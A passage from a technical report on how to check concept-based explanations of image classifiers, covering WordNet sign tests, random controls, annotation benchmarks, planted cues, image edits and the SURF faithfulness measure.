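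This result supports the formulas, but it probably doesn't test a detector. The method works from labelled examples, and Feng and colleagues consider it an advantage that they don't have to learn the concept. They don't say where the concept values in this experiment came from, but the most likely source is ImageNet's own class labels, grouped by WordNet.

With such labels, the signs in the first direction would be correct for almost any group of classes. Suppose an analyst groups "teapot", "trombone" and eleven other arbitrary classes and calls the result a concept. If 70% of the images that the target assigns to "teapot" show teapots, at least 70% of them contain the "concept", and the score is at least +0.40. A real family differs from an arbitrary group in the size of its scores. If 70% of the "Persian cat" predictions are correct and another 25% show other felines, the score for "feline"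 is +0.90. The extra 0.50 comes from the target confusing similar animals.

Replacing the labels with a detector makes the test more informative, but it is still easy to pass. If every image in a class contains the concept, the class-conditioned score is 2s − 1, where s is the detector's sensitivity in that class. If none does, the score is 2r − 1, where r is the false-positive rate. The signs are therefore right whenever s is above 50% and r is below 50%, so a detector that finds 55% of the felines and wrongly marks 45% of the wolves would pass. The detector from the third section, which found 95% of house cats and 20% of wild cats, would fail because it would score +0.90 for the five house-cat classes and −0.60 for the eight wild-cat classes.

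### Trained classifiers in place of labels

The complete test would involve training one image classifier per concept and taking the expected signs of the scores from a class hierarchy. No published study seems to have done this, though two come close.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) compares existing classifiers for 40 facial attributes, such as "smiling" and "pointy nose", two at a time. The two classifiers in each pair correspond to the target classifier and the concept detector in this report.

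1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, encodes a photograph for which the first classifier's output is positive.
2. The researchers change the code in the direction that lowers the first classifier's output, until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again.
3. The autoencoder turns the new code into an altered photograph.
4. They run both classifiers on the rebuilt original and the altered photograph, and divide the change in the second output by the change in the first.

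A ratio of 1 means that the two outputs fall by the same amount, 0 means that the second doesn't change, and −1 means that the second rises by as much as the first falls. The ratio resembles a gradient score, but it measures a change large enough to alter the decision. The ratios were averaged over 400 images per attribute.

Many signs matched common sense. "Smiling" was positively related to "mouth slightly open", and in two sample photographs "pointy nose" was negatively related to "big nose". But "pointy nose" was also positively related to "arched eyebrows", which Cohen and colleagues consider unintuitive and probably spurious. "Male" and "big nose" often occurred together in both the labels and the predictions, but the ratio between them was low. A co-occurrence score and a gradient score can therefore differ for a pair even when both are correct.

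Cohen and colleagues do not give a success rate for the signs. They chose which attributes to display because their relationships were intuitive or unintuitive, and they judged the signs by common sense. They consider a positive sign for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" a success because smiling lifts the cheeks, but someone could also explain a score near zero by pointing out that cheekbones don't move. Such explanations are harder to make for nested categories.

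In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) trained linear classifiers on a network's activations to recognise categories at several levels of the WordNet hierarchy, such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal". They wanted to know which of the network's units contribute to each category, so they did not compute signed scores for classes. Their "bird" classifier also responded to the wheels of cars, which they attribute to units that contribute to both "bird" and "car". If that classifier were used as the concept detector, "bird" could wrongly score positive for "sports car".

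### Moving the comparison class further away

A sign test becomes harder when the comparison class is more similar. Evidence of a dog is enough to tell a beagle from a fire engine, but telling it from an English foxhound requires features that most dogs lack. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) studied this effect in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They explain the difference between two logits, such as beagle minus foxhound, so a positive score means a concept favours the beagle over the foxhound.

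Their concepts come from an automatic procedure that breaks down the activations for a class's images into ten recurring patterns. The amount of each pattern can vary but is never negative. To score a pattern, the researchers add up gradients of the logit difference along a path to the image, much as De Santis and colleagues do. The path starts with all patterns absent.

One of the ten patterns typical of beagle images scored strongly negative against the foxhound, meaning that it favoured the foxhound. Splitting the score into its effects on each logit showed that several patterns raised both logits by large amounts, which partly cancelled. More patterns favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with beagles less often. The sign of a concept's score is therefore hard to predict for two related classes, even when the concept clearly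 belongs to one of them.

The hierarchy experiment covered twelve target classes from different parts of ImageNet. For each target, Visser and colleagues chose comparison classes at increasing distances in the WordNet tree. They intervened on the two highest-ranked patterns and measured two changes. The fine effect is the change in the difference between the two classes' logits, and the group effect is the change in a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else. They combined them as

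specificity = fine effect / (fine effect + group effect),

ignoring the direction of each change. If the beagle–foxhound difference changes by 1 and the dog contrast by 3, the specificity is 0.25, which means that the patterns mostly carry evidence of dogs in general. At 0.5 the two effects are equal.

For beagle and foxhound, specificity was low when the broader group was "dog" or "carnivore". It tended to rise with broader groups and more distant comparison classes. Visser and colleagues summarised this trend with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is positive when two orderings tend to agree. Tau was consistently positive across the target classes.

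These results show that distance in the hierarchy measurably affects the scores. They do not test the sign of a human concept's score, because automatically extracted patterns have no agreed names from which to predict a sign, and specificity ignores signs. But an analyst can test signs by replacing the patterns with named detectors and keeping the same sequence of comparison classes. For "feline", the Persian cat logit should rise relative to the logits of wolves, rabbits and fire engines, while the comparison with Siamese cats has no predicted sign.

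### Finding the cause of a wrong sign

Suppose "feline" has a class-conditioned score of +0.90 for "Persian cat" but −0.60 for "cheetah". The analyst can check the possible causes in the following order, leaving the checks that take more work until last.

1. **The expectation.** Replace the target's predictions with the true classes and the detector's decisions with true concept labels, then compute the score again. No model is involved, so if the sign is still negative, the expectation was wrong for this score. For "cheetah" the result is +1, so the expectation holds. A gradient score can't be computed from labels, and the analyst has to check the expected sign by reasoning, as in the table above.
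2. **The score.** Compute a second score from the same two models, for example the covariance, or the logit minus the average logit in place of the probability. If only one of them has the wrong sign, the cause may be the choice of score. The confidence interval should also exclude zero before anyone looks for a deeper cause.
3. **The detector.** Label 50 of the images that the target assigns to "cheetah". If 49 of them show felines, the score from labels is +0.96, and the detector is at fault for marking only 20% of the images. For a gradient score, train further detectors on other photographs and see whether the sign changes. Cohen and colleagues recommend this, since classifiers trained on different datasets are less likely to share a mistake.
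4. **The target model.** If the labels also give a negative score, the target assigns "cheetah" mostly to images without felines, and the score has revealed a fault in the target. For a gradient score, keep the detector and replace the target with another network trained on the same classes.

Cohen and colleagues made the comparison in step 4 with Waterbirds, the pictures of birds placed on land or water, using a detector for each background. A classifier that identifies waterbirds by the bird alone should have a ratio near zero with both detectors. An ordinary classifier had ratios of +0.35 with the water detector and −0.36 with the land detector. A classifier trained with GroupDRO, a method that reduces the errors in each combination of bird and background, had ratios of +0.25 and −0.22. Its AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary classifier. Both classifiers were tested with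 the same detectors, so the difference in their ratios must come from the classifiers themselves.

The remaining +0.25 is harder to attribute. Cohen and colleagues trained the background detectors on pictures from the same dataset, in which waterbirds tend to appear on water. These detectors may have learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds. Testing the detectors on pictures of water without birds would help to show whether they did.

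When several signs are wrong, their pattern also suggests a cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One concept has wrong signs for many classes | The detector for that concept |
| One class has wrong signs for many concepts | The target's output for that class, or too few images |
| A broad concept has the wrong sign for all its child classes | An expectation that ignores the base rate |
| The sign changes when the analyst retrains the detector | Too few examples, or features that always occur together |
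| Scores are near zero where the hierarchy predicts a clear sign | The target and the detector use different features |

Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example of the last pattern, in which a cow classifier relies only on whether the picture shows a beach, and a beach classifier relies only on whether it shows a cow. Removing the beach changes the cow classifier's output but not the beach classifier's, so the ratio is zero even though the cow classifier depends entirely on the beach.

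The hierarchy can also create a wrong expectation. WordNet lists hyenas under "canine", while zoologists place them closer to cats. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) explain in *Hypernym Bias* that a WordNet category can have several parents, and that researchers often use a simplified version that keeps only one. In the full version, domestic cats belong to both "cat" and "domestic animal", and dogs also belong to "domestic animal". A positive "feline" score for "beagle" could therefore reflect what pets have in common, such as being photographed indoors. That would still be an error for a "feline" detector, but the full hierarchy helps explain it.

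### What a pass leaves open

A detector can pass the feline–wolf test without recognising felines. For example, a "non-canine mammal" detector marks every cat and no wolf, so all its signs are correct. The table compares several such concepts on a wider range of animals, assuming each detector recognises its own concept perfectly.

| What the detector recognises | House cats | Wild cats | Wolves | Mongooses | Rabbits | Fire engines |
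|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feline | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Non-canine mammal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| House cat | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Carnivore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mammal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The scores for wolves distinguish a "feline" detector from a "carnivore" or "mammal" detector, and the scores for wild cats distinguish it from a "house cat" detector. Only the scores for mongooses and rabbits distinguish it from a "non-canine mammal" detector.

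A shared shortcut can also produce the right sign. Cohen and colleagues describe a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both lower their outputs when a picture shows a beach. Their ratio is positive even if neither recognises an animal. Someone who expected cows and chickens to be related as farm animals would count this as a success, although the feature the classifiers share is the beach. Cohen and colleagues therefore treat an attribute's name only as the label of a classifier, and do not assume that the classifier represents the concept.

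Thirteen correct signs are also weaker evidence than they seem. If each sign were an independent coin toss, all thirteen would be correct by chance only once in 8,192 attempts. But the scores all come from one detector and one target, and the classes share visual features. If the detector actually responds to fur, it will give all thirteen felines a positive score together. For an average of n scores whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent scores is

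n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With thirteen scores and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.9.

Testing more concepts provides less additional evidence if their detectors also share features. In the network that Wang and colleagues studied, one unit contributed strongly to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also to "canine" and "bird". The face classifiers that Cohen and colleagues studied differed only in their last layer. A fault in a shared unit or layer can therefore affect the signs of many scores in the same way.

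Success with "feline" also doesn't validate a "striped" detector, even if the analyst trained both in the same way. The two learn from different photographs and can pick up different shortcuts. Categories like "feline" may also be unusually easy. Malashin and colleagues tracked four types of network during training and found that all four nearly reached their final accuracy on broad WordNet categories in the early epochs, or passes through the training images, but took longer to tell individual classes apart. They argue that classes in a family share frequent features, which a network learns first. The WordNet tree of nouns has no comparable branch for striped things. Tigers and tabbies are felines, and zebras are related to horses.

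For "striped", the analyst can instead compare closely related animals with different coats. The score should be higher for "tiger" than for "lion", and higher for "zebra" than for "sorrel", ImageNet's class for a reddish horse. These expectations come from people's knowledge of animals, so the analyst should write them down in advance as well. A detector could still pass by recognising tigers and zebras individually, so it is useful to test striped shirts and fabrics too.

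### Graded siblings

The feline–wolf test is stricter if the analyst replaces the single contrast with a series of classes that are increasingly close to the concept. For "feline", the series could run from fire engines through birds and rabbits to wolves and bears, and finally to mongooses and meerkats. A lack of response from the detector is more informative for the closest relatives, which is why Hoang-Xuan and colleagues use sibling categories as negative examples.

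With the class-conditioned measure, feline classes should score positive and classes outside the family negative. If "mongoose" also scores positive, the detector's concept is too broad, and the positive scores in the series show roughly how far it extends. A gradient score may change more gradually, because mongooses share fur, claws and whiskers with cats, so the analyst can require only that felines score above their closest relatives.

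The series should also include felines that the detector has never seen. A detector trained on all thirteen feline classes might pass by learning each class separately, without representing anything they have in common. Training on nine classes and testing on the other four makes it harder to pass this way. The four should include both house cats and wild cats, since withholding only house cats could leave the detector without examples of half the concept.

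### A null distribution from random subtrees

A test also needs a measure of how often its result would occur by chance. Malashin and colleagues had to show that networks learn WordNet categories early because of the categories' meaning, and not just because any problem with fewer categories is easier. They therefore built random categories of the same sizes. For example, they replaced "animals" and "artifacts" with two equally large groups of randomly assigned classes, and could then compare the same network's accuracy on the real and random groups.

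*ExpertLens* (2025) used a similar control for model units that respond to particular concepts. Of the units shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% also responded to "animal". When the researchers assigned concepts to categories at random, this hierarchical pattern disappeared.

For a "feline" score, a comparison with random groups of single classes makes it too easy for the family to stand out. Classes from different parts of the tree have little in common, so their scores vary independently and largely average out, while the scores of related classes rise and fall together. If the errors of thirteen related scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their average is about 2.6 times what it would be if the scores were independent. A family could therefore look exceptional only because its scores are correlated.

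Random subtrees avoid this problem because each one is itself a family.

1. Choose WordNet subtrees that don't overlap and contain about as many ImageNet classes as "feline", such as snakes or groups of musical instruments. Draw them at random from all that qualify.
2. Compute the "feline" score for every class in each subtree, using the same detector and the same formula.
3. Average the scores within each subtree.
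4. Find the rank of the feline average among all the averages.

If felines rank first among 40 subtrees, including their own, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, assuming the feline subtree is no different from the rest. The 1,000 classes contain at most 76 separate groups of thirteen, so this test can't give a probability below about 1.3%. A high rank also doesn't rule out the "non-canine mammal" detector unless the comparison includes enough other mammals. The analyst should therefore report the graded siblings alongside the rank.

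Random groups of single classes are still useful for checking the training procedure. The analyst picks thirteen arbitrary classes, trains a detector on nine of them and scores the other four with it, then repeats this with many groups. Nothing connects the four withheld classes to the nine, so they should score no higher than classes outside the group. If they score as high as the withheld felines did, the feline result is not evidence of anything specific to felines.

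## Checking scores against controls, known answers and edited images

A class hierarchy predicts the signs of scores but not their sizes, and it has no branch for concepts like "striped". Four other checks can help. Random controls need only computing time. Comparing scores with annotations requires labelled images, and planting a known answer requires training new target models. Editing the concept in or out of photographs takes the most work, because people have to inspect the results.

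### Random controls

A random control repeats the calculation with something meaningless in place of the concept. The significance test that Kim and colleagues designed for TCAV randomises only the counterexamples:

1. Choose the concept photographs, for example 30 pictures of striped things, along with a class such as "zebra" and a layer of the target.
2. Draw a set of random photographs as counterexamples, train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart, and compute the TCAV score for the class.
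3. Repeat step 2 with new counterexamples, typically 500 times, keeping the same concept photographs.
4. Compare the mean of the scores with the neutral value of 0.5, using a two-sided t-test: t = (mean − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √500).
5. Keep the concept only if the p-value is below α/2, for example 0.025 if α is 0.05. Dividing by two is a Bonferroni correction, which allows for two hypotheses.

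In one layer of a standard network, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", but the test removed it. Among the concept vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

With 500 runs, the test can detect differences that are too small to matter. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 tested against 0.5 gives t = 4.5, which is highly significant. The correction for two hypotheses is also too weak for a long list of concepts. An analyst who tests 100 concepts should divide α by 100.

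A more serious weakness is that all 500 runs use the same concept photographs. Bai and colleagues point out that at the last hidden layer the directional derivative is the same for every image, so the TCAV score there is always 0 or 1. Suppose an analyst uses 30 random photographs as the "concept" and 30 more as counterexamples, and takes the difference between the two averages as the direction. The score is then 1 whenever the concept photographs have the higher average class logit, so if their average happens to be unusually high, most runs will give a score of 1. The mean score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the t-test rejects 0.5 unless the mean lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. This meaningless concept therefore passes the test about 90% of the time. The problem is probably milder in earlier layers, where the gradient varies between images.

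Randomising the concept photographs as well solves this problem. The analyst draws 99 random sets of the same size, puts each through the whole procedure, and compares their mean scores with the real concept's. If the real concept's mean score is further from 0.5 than all 99, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100. In the last-layer example, a concept would need a mean score above 0.975 or below 0.025 to be significant at the 5% level.

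A similar control keeps the original photographs but shuffles their "concept" and "no concept" labels. The analyst then retrains the detector and recomputes the score. The detector's held-out accuracy should be near 50%, and over many shuffles the gradient scores should centre on the neutral value. For a co-occurrence score, the analyst need only shuffle the detector's decisions among the images. The class-conditioned measure does not then fall to zero. If the detector marks 10% of all images, shuffling gives a score of about −0.80 for every class, and the analyst should compare the real score with that value.

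These controls can't show whether a detector has learned a shortcut. A "cow" detector that recognises grass will easily outscore detectors trained on random photographs, because grass is a real feature that the target classifier may well use.

Researchers can also randomise the target's weights. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which heatmaps from networks with random weights resembled those from trained ones, which suggests that the heatmaps revealed little about what the networks had learned. For a concept score, the simplest version resets only the target's output layer. The activations stay the same, so the analyst can keep the probe, but each class's logit now depends on random weights. Over many resets, "feline" should score positive for "Persian cat" about half the time. If it nearly always scores positive, the score does not depend on what the target learned about Persian cats.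 After resetting the whole network, the analyst must retrain the probe, because its old direction has no meaning in the new activations.

### Agreement with annotations

The table gives fuller results from Bai and colleagues' bird benchmark. It shows the share of each bird's labelled attributes that ranked in the top 30, 40 and 50 of the 112 attributes.

| Target network | Score | Top 30 | Top 40 | Top 50 |
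|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | TCAV | 73.5% | 83.0% | 89.5% |
| Inception v3 | Concept Gradient | 98.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| ResNet50 | TCAV | 61.5% | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| ResNet50 | Concept Gradient | 97.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| VGG16 | TCAV | 72.2% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| VGG16 | Concept Gradient | 97.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| None | Random ranking | 26.8% | 35.7% | 44.6% |

According to the paper's introduction, the Concept Gradient's best top-30 result is only 6% higher than TCAV's best, and its advantage averaged over layers is 30%. But the top-30 gaps in the table are 25, 36 and 25 percentage points, and no pair of figures there gives 6%. The introduction may describe an earlier version of the experiment. Both accounts favour the Concept Gradient, but the size of its advantage is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison.

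Bai and colleagues also tested the co-occurrence method of Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili. It placed 55% of the labelled attributes in the top 30 when it scored how necessary each attribute is for the species, and 10% when it scored how sufficient each one is. They explain the 10% by noting that no single attribute is enough to identify a species. That would explain low scores, but not a ranking worse than chance, because attributes the species lacks should score even lower than those it has if the models are accurate. The 10% may therefore reflect this implementation more than co-occurrence scores in general.

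An analyst could do very well on this benchmark while ignoring the target, by ranking the attributes by the detectors' outputs. The best detectors here agreed with 97% of the labels, so this ranking would put most of the labelled attributes near the top.

A second benchmark on the same birds shows this effect. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. In such a model, linear probes convert an existing network's activations to concept values, and a newly trained linear layer predicts the species from these values. A concept's contribution to a prediction is its value multiplied by its weight for that species. Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts in three ways and checked whether the labels marked the highest-ranked ones as present. The table covers the images the model classified correctly.

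| Concepts ranked by | Top concept present | Average for the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| Weight | 48.5% | 44.8% |
| Contribution (value × weight) | 55.4% | 45.8% |

In 49.3% of all test images, the concept with the largest contribution was present. The ranking that leaves out the weights agreed most with the labels, even though the weights determine how the model uses the concepts.

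The 55% is still a bad sign, but probably not for the importance scores. The species prediction is a weighted sum of the concept values, so the contributions are exact for this rebuilt classifier. In one photograph of an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. The "white throat" probe may respond to something else. Alternatively, the probe may have given a negative value and the concept may have had a negative weight, which would make the contribution positive and mean that the absence of a white throat counted as evidence for a redstart. The signs of the value and the weight would show which explanation applies.

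A test of location suggests that the probes are a source of error. Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the concepts to body parts and mapped where in the image each concept's evidence came from. For the top concept, the one-twelfth of the image with the strongest evidence contained the centre of the matching body part 13.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a randomly placed region of the same size. With half the image, the figure was 59%, compared with 50% by chance. They describe their measures as sanity checks, which do not directly measure how useful an explanation is.

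An expert's expectations can also be a misleading standard. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. A check against the doctors' criteria would count this as an error in the score. But the network often classified grade 1 cases as grade 2, so the score probably reflected a fault in the network.

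Some concepts are missing from the annotations. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) automatically extracted concepts from a network and compared them with annotated object parts. One concept corresponded to ships' masts, which nobody had annotated, and another to the blaze on a dog's face, which was finer than any annotated part. They therefore measured a concept's consistency without annotations. They used a second network, DINOv2, to compare the image regions that activate the concept, then subtracted the similarity expected for random regions. The same measure could show whether a "striped" detector responds to similar things in different photographs, but not whether those things are stripes.

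### Planting a known answer

If researchers control what a target model learns, they can compare a score with the correct answer. In the sine-function test described earlier, the answer followed from the formula. With image classifiers, researchers usually plant a cue in the training pictures.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV with the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that they also used to test heatmaps. They trained four networks on these pictures, with a different amount of noise in the captions for each. With 30% noise, for example, a random word replaced the correct caption in 30% of the pictures. They again used accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate how much each network relied on the picture. They trained the "picture" detectors on photographs of each class and the "caption" detectors on captions over scrambled pixels.

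The TCAV scores followed the measured accuracies. For cucumbers, both the score for the picture and the accuracy without captions rose with the amount of noise. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture at every noise level, even when the captions were always correct. Planting a cue does not guarantee that the target will use it, so researchers have to measure how much the target depends on it. The experiment supports the order of the TCAV scores more than their exact values, because accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of that dependence.

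A more exact measure comes from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), by Goyal, Feder and colleagues. For a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0), they define

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)].

Here "do" means setting the concept to a given value, and E is the average over the images that a specified process then generates. For a concept with several values, such as coat pattern, the formula compares two at a time, for example striped with spotted.

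A concept's causal effect on the target classifier's output can differ greatly from its association with that output. Suppose grass appears in 80% of pictures with a cow and 20% of those without. The target's "cow" output is 3 when a picture contains grass and 0 otherwise, whether or not there is a cow. Its average output is 2.4 for pictures with a cow and 0.6 for those without, a difference of 1.8. But adding or removing the cow without changing the grass leaves the output the same, so the cow's causal effect is zero.

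The answer depends on how the process generates the images. If adding a cow also changes the background, so that grass appears in 80% of the pictures with a cow and 20% of those without one, the cow's effect includes the effect of the grass and is 1.8 again. Researchers therefore have to state what stays fixed when the concept changes. This is easy in a simulation, as with the coloured shapes of Rane and colleagues.

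An analyst can run a similar test before using a new scoring method.

1. Choose a cue that is easy to add and remove, such as a striped border, and two classes.
2. Train several target models in which the cue matches the class in 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the training images. At 50% it contains no information about the class.
3. Measure each target's dependence by adding the cue to test images, removing it, and comparing the outputs.
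4. Train a detector for the cue on separate images and compute its scores for all the targets.
5. Check whether the scores have the same signs and the same order as the measured effects. For a target that does not depend on the cue, the score should be no more extreme than those from random controls.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a detector trained on images in which a second feature, such as a colour tint, usually accompanies the cue.

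Step 6 deliberately gives the detector a shortcut to measure how much the shortcut distorts the scores. Without this step, the test is easy, because a detector can learn a border or a caption almost perfectly. Passing the test shows that the formula and the training procedure can work, but not that a particular "feline" detector works on a real target.

### Editing the concept in photographs

When the target already exists, the analyst can change the concept in its input. For "striped" and "zebra", the analyst removes the stripes from a set of zebra photographs, changes nothing else, and measures how much the zebra logit falls. A positive Concept Gradient score predicts a fall. To predict its size, the analyst multiplies the score by the change in the detector's output, g, and compares the result with the measured fall. If the score is 0.5 and removing the stripes lowers g by 6, the predicted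 fall is 3.

A different result doesn't necessarily mean the score is wrong, because the logit may have levelled off, as in the earlier zebra example. Fading the stripes in steps helps separate the two cases. The effect of the first slight fading should agree with the gradient, and removing the stripes completely shows whether the classifier relies on them.

The target may also react to the editing itself. Kumar and Ahuja raise this objection to tests that delete concepts by greying out pixels or setting activations to zero in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026). They argue that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that the model can behave unpredictably because the altered input may be unlike anything it was trained on. They cite an attack in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs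 to hide its dependence on undesirable features. They conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and do not use them.

Realistic edits reduce this problem, and the analyst can measure what remains with a sham edit, using the same software to repaint the zebra's coat with its stripes in place. If removing the stripes lowers the logit by 4.9 and repainting them lowers it by 1.5, about 3.4 of the fall is due to the missing stripes, assuming the two edits otherwise disturb the image equally. Photographs of striped and plain versions of the same shirt need no editing, but such pairs exist for few concepts.

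### When a classifier judges the edit

Researchers have to confirm that the edit changed only the concept. For thousands of images, they often use a classifier to check this, which can make the test circular. Suppose a "cow" detector relies on grass, and an editing program changes photographs until the detector no longer detects a cow. The program may remove the grass and leave the cow. If the same detector is used to check the edited image, its output will still indicate that the cow is gone. If the target classifier also relies on grass, its output will change sharply, and the "cow" score will appear correct.

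The program may even find an adversarial change, which alters a classifier's output but is barely visible to people. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021), by Hvilshøj and colleagues, examined the measures researchers use to evaluate edited images. On FakeMNIST, a deliberately simple dataset, all the measures behaved as expected. On handwritten digits and photographs of faces, they were less reliable and often rated tiny, adversarial-like changes as good edits. Such changes tend to work only on the model they were made for, so the paper recommends evaluating the edits with other models. It also recommends reporting measures of realism together with measures of whether the class really changed.

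*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) replaces human experts with a committee of other classifiers trained on the same data as the target. Its oracle score is the share of edited images that the target and the committee assign to the same class. The paper calls this a "cheap though not perfect proxy" for human judgement. The score needs to be read alongside the share of edits that changed the target's prediction. The target and the committee usually agree on ordinary photographs, so an editing program that left every image unchanged would get a high oracle score.

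A committee trained on the same data is only partly independent, because its members can learn the same shortcut as the target. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own six measures, which all rely on classifiers. It calls them "structurally blind" to a change that affects all the classifiers' decisions without altering the content of the picture, so an adversarial pattern that fools every classifier trained on the data could score well. The paper also rejects the common practice of rewarding edits for staying close to the original image. Many faint changes spread over the whole picture would score well by that standard, but the user would learn nothing from them.

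The safest way to check the edits is to have a person compare the original and edited pictures without knowing how the target responded. Two people can compare 50 pairs in a short time, and the analyst should discard failed edits before looking at the target's outputs. For a larger set, a classifier trained on different photographs is a better choice than one trained on the target's data, provided its labels closely match people's on a sample.

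Unusual scores for many unrelated concepts may also be a sign that the target is not processing edited photographs as it does ordinary pictures. Kim and colleagues made adversarial images from random noise and from photographs of things other than zebras, and the network classified these images as zebras with 99% to 100% confidence. Their TCAV scores were distributed differently from those of real zebras. The evidence is weak because the experiment was small and covered only one simple kind of attack.

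### Reproducing the target's output

Kumar and Ahuja propose testing an explanation by using it to predict the target's outputs. Their measure, SURF, takes a set of concepts, the amount of each one in an image, and its importance for every class. The predicted logit for a class is the sum of amount × importance over all concepts. They use a simple sum because a more complicated formula could predict the outputs well even from a poor explanation.

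They measure the error in two ways. One is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual logits over all classes. The other converts both sets of logits to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1. The second measure emphasises the predicted class, while the first gives every class equal weight, so each can reveal errors that the other misses.

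Before using SURF, they checked that it gave worse results for worse explanations. They started with a perfect explanation, taken from the output layer of a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally made the concepts random too. They compared SURF with two earlier measures, ICE-Eval and C-SHAP-Eval. The table gives the error in the probabilities.

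| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE-Eval | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| C-SHAP-Eval | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE-Eval doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect that they are random. The version of C-SHAP-Eval shown gave its best result for random concepts. It trains a small network with about a million parameters to turn the concepts into a prediction, and that network evidently compensated for the random concepts.

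Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. The errors in the predicted probabilities ranged from 0.195 to 0.932. Several methods predicted the target's top class almost perfectly but the other probabilities badly. For example, one matched the target's top class 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the target. Part of the error arises because most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, and those concepts describe images of other classes poorly.

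SURF was not designed for concepts defined by detectors. It does not apply to a single score, such as a "feline" score for "Persian cat", because such a score is not meant to predict the whole logit. It also doesn't apply to scores from intermediate layers, where the relation between concepts and outputs is nonlinear. An analyst could adapt it to a set of linear probes at the last hidden layer by using the probes' outputs as the concept amounts and their scores as the importances.

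Joint scores would do better than individual ones on this version, because individual scores count more than once whatever the concepts share. Individual scores did much better on the bird benchmark, so the two checks can rank the scores differently. SURF tests whether the scores add up to the output, and the bird benchmark tests whether they match what people see.

Even a perfect result would not show that the concepts have the right names. A "cow" probe that detects grass contributes the same amount to the sum whatever its name. With enough different probes, suitable importances can reproduce the logits exactly, even if every probe is meaningless. To test the names, the analyst can replace the probes' yes/no outputs with human labels and predict the logits again. If the error grows a lot, the probes carry information that their names do not describe.

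The table lists the errors that each check can reveal and those it is likely to miss.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random concept photographs or shuffled labels | Scores no more extreme than chance produces | Shortcuts, wrong sizes |
| Random target weights | Scores that do not depend on what the target learned | Shortcuts, wrong sizes |
| Annotations | Detectors that mark absent concepts or respond to the wrong part of the image | Concepts that are present but unused |
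| Planted cues | Sign and magnitude errors caused by the formula or the training procedure | Faults in the detector or target of the real study |
| Edited images, judged by people | Sign errors and large magnitude errors, including those from shortcuts | Errors for concepts that nobody can edit separately, such as "feline" |
| Edited images, judged by a classifier | The same errors, if the judge does not share the detector's or target's faults | Shared shortcuts, adversarial changes that fool every model |
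| SURF, adapted to linear probes | Sets of scores that do not add up to the target's output | Wrongly named concepts, errors in a single score |
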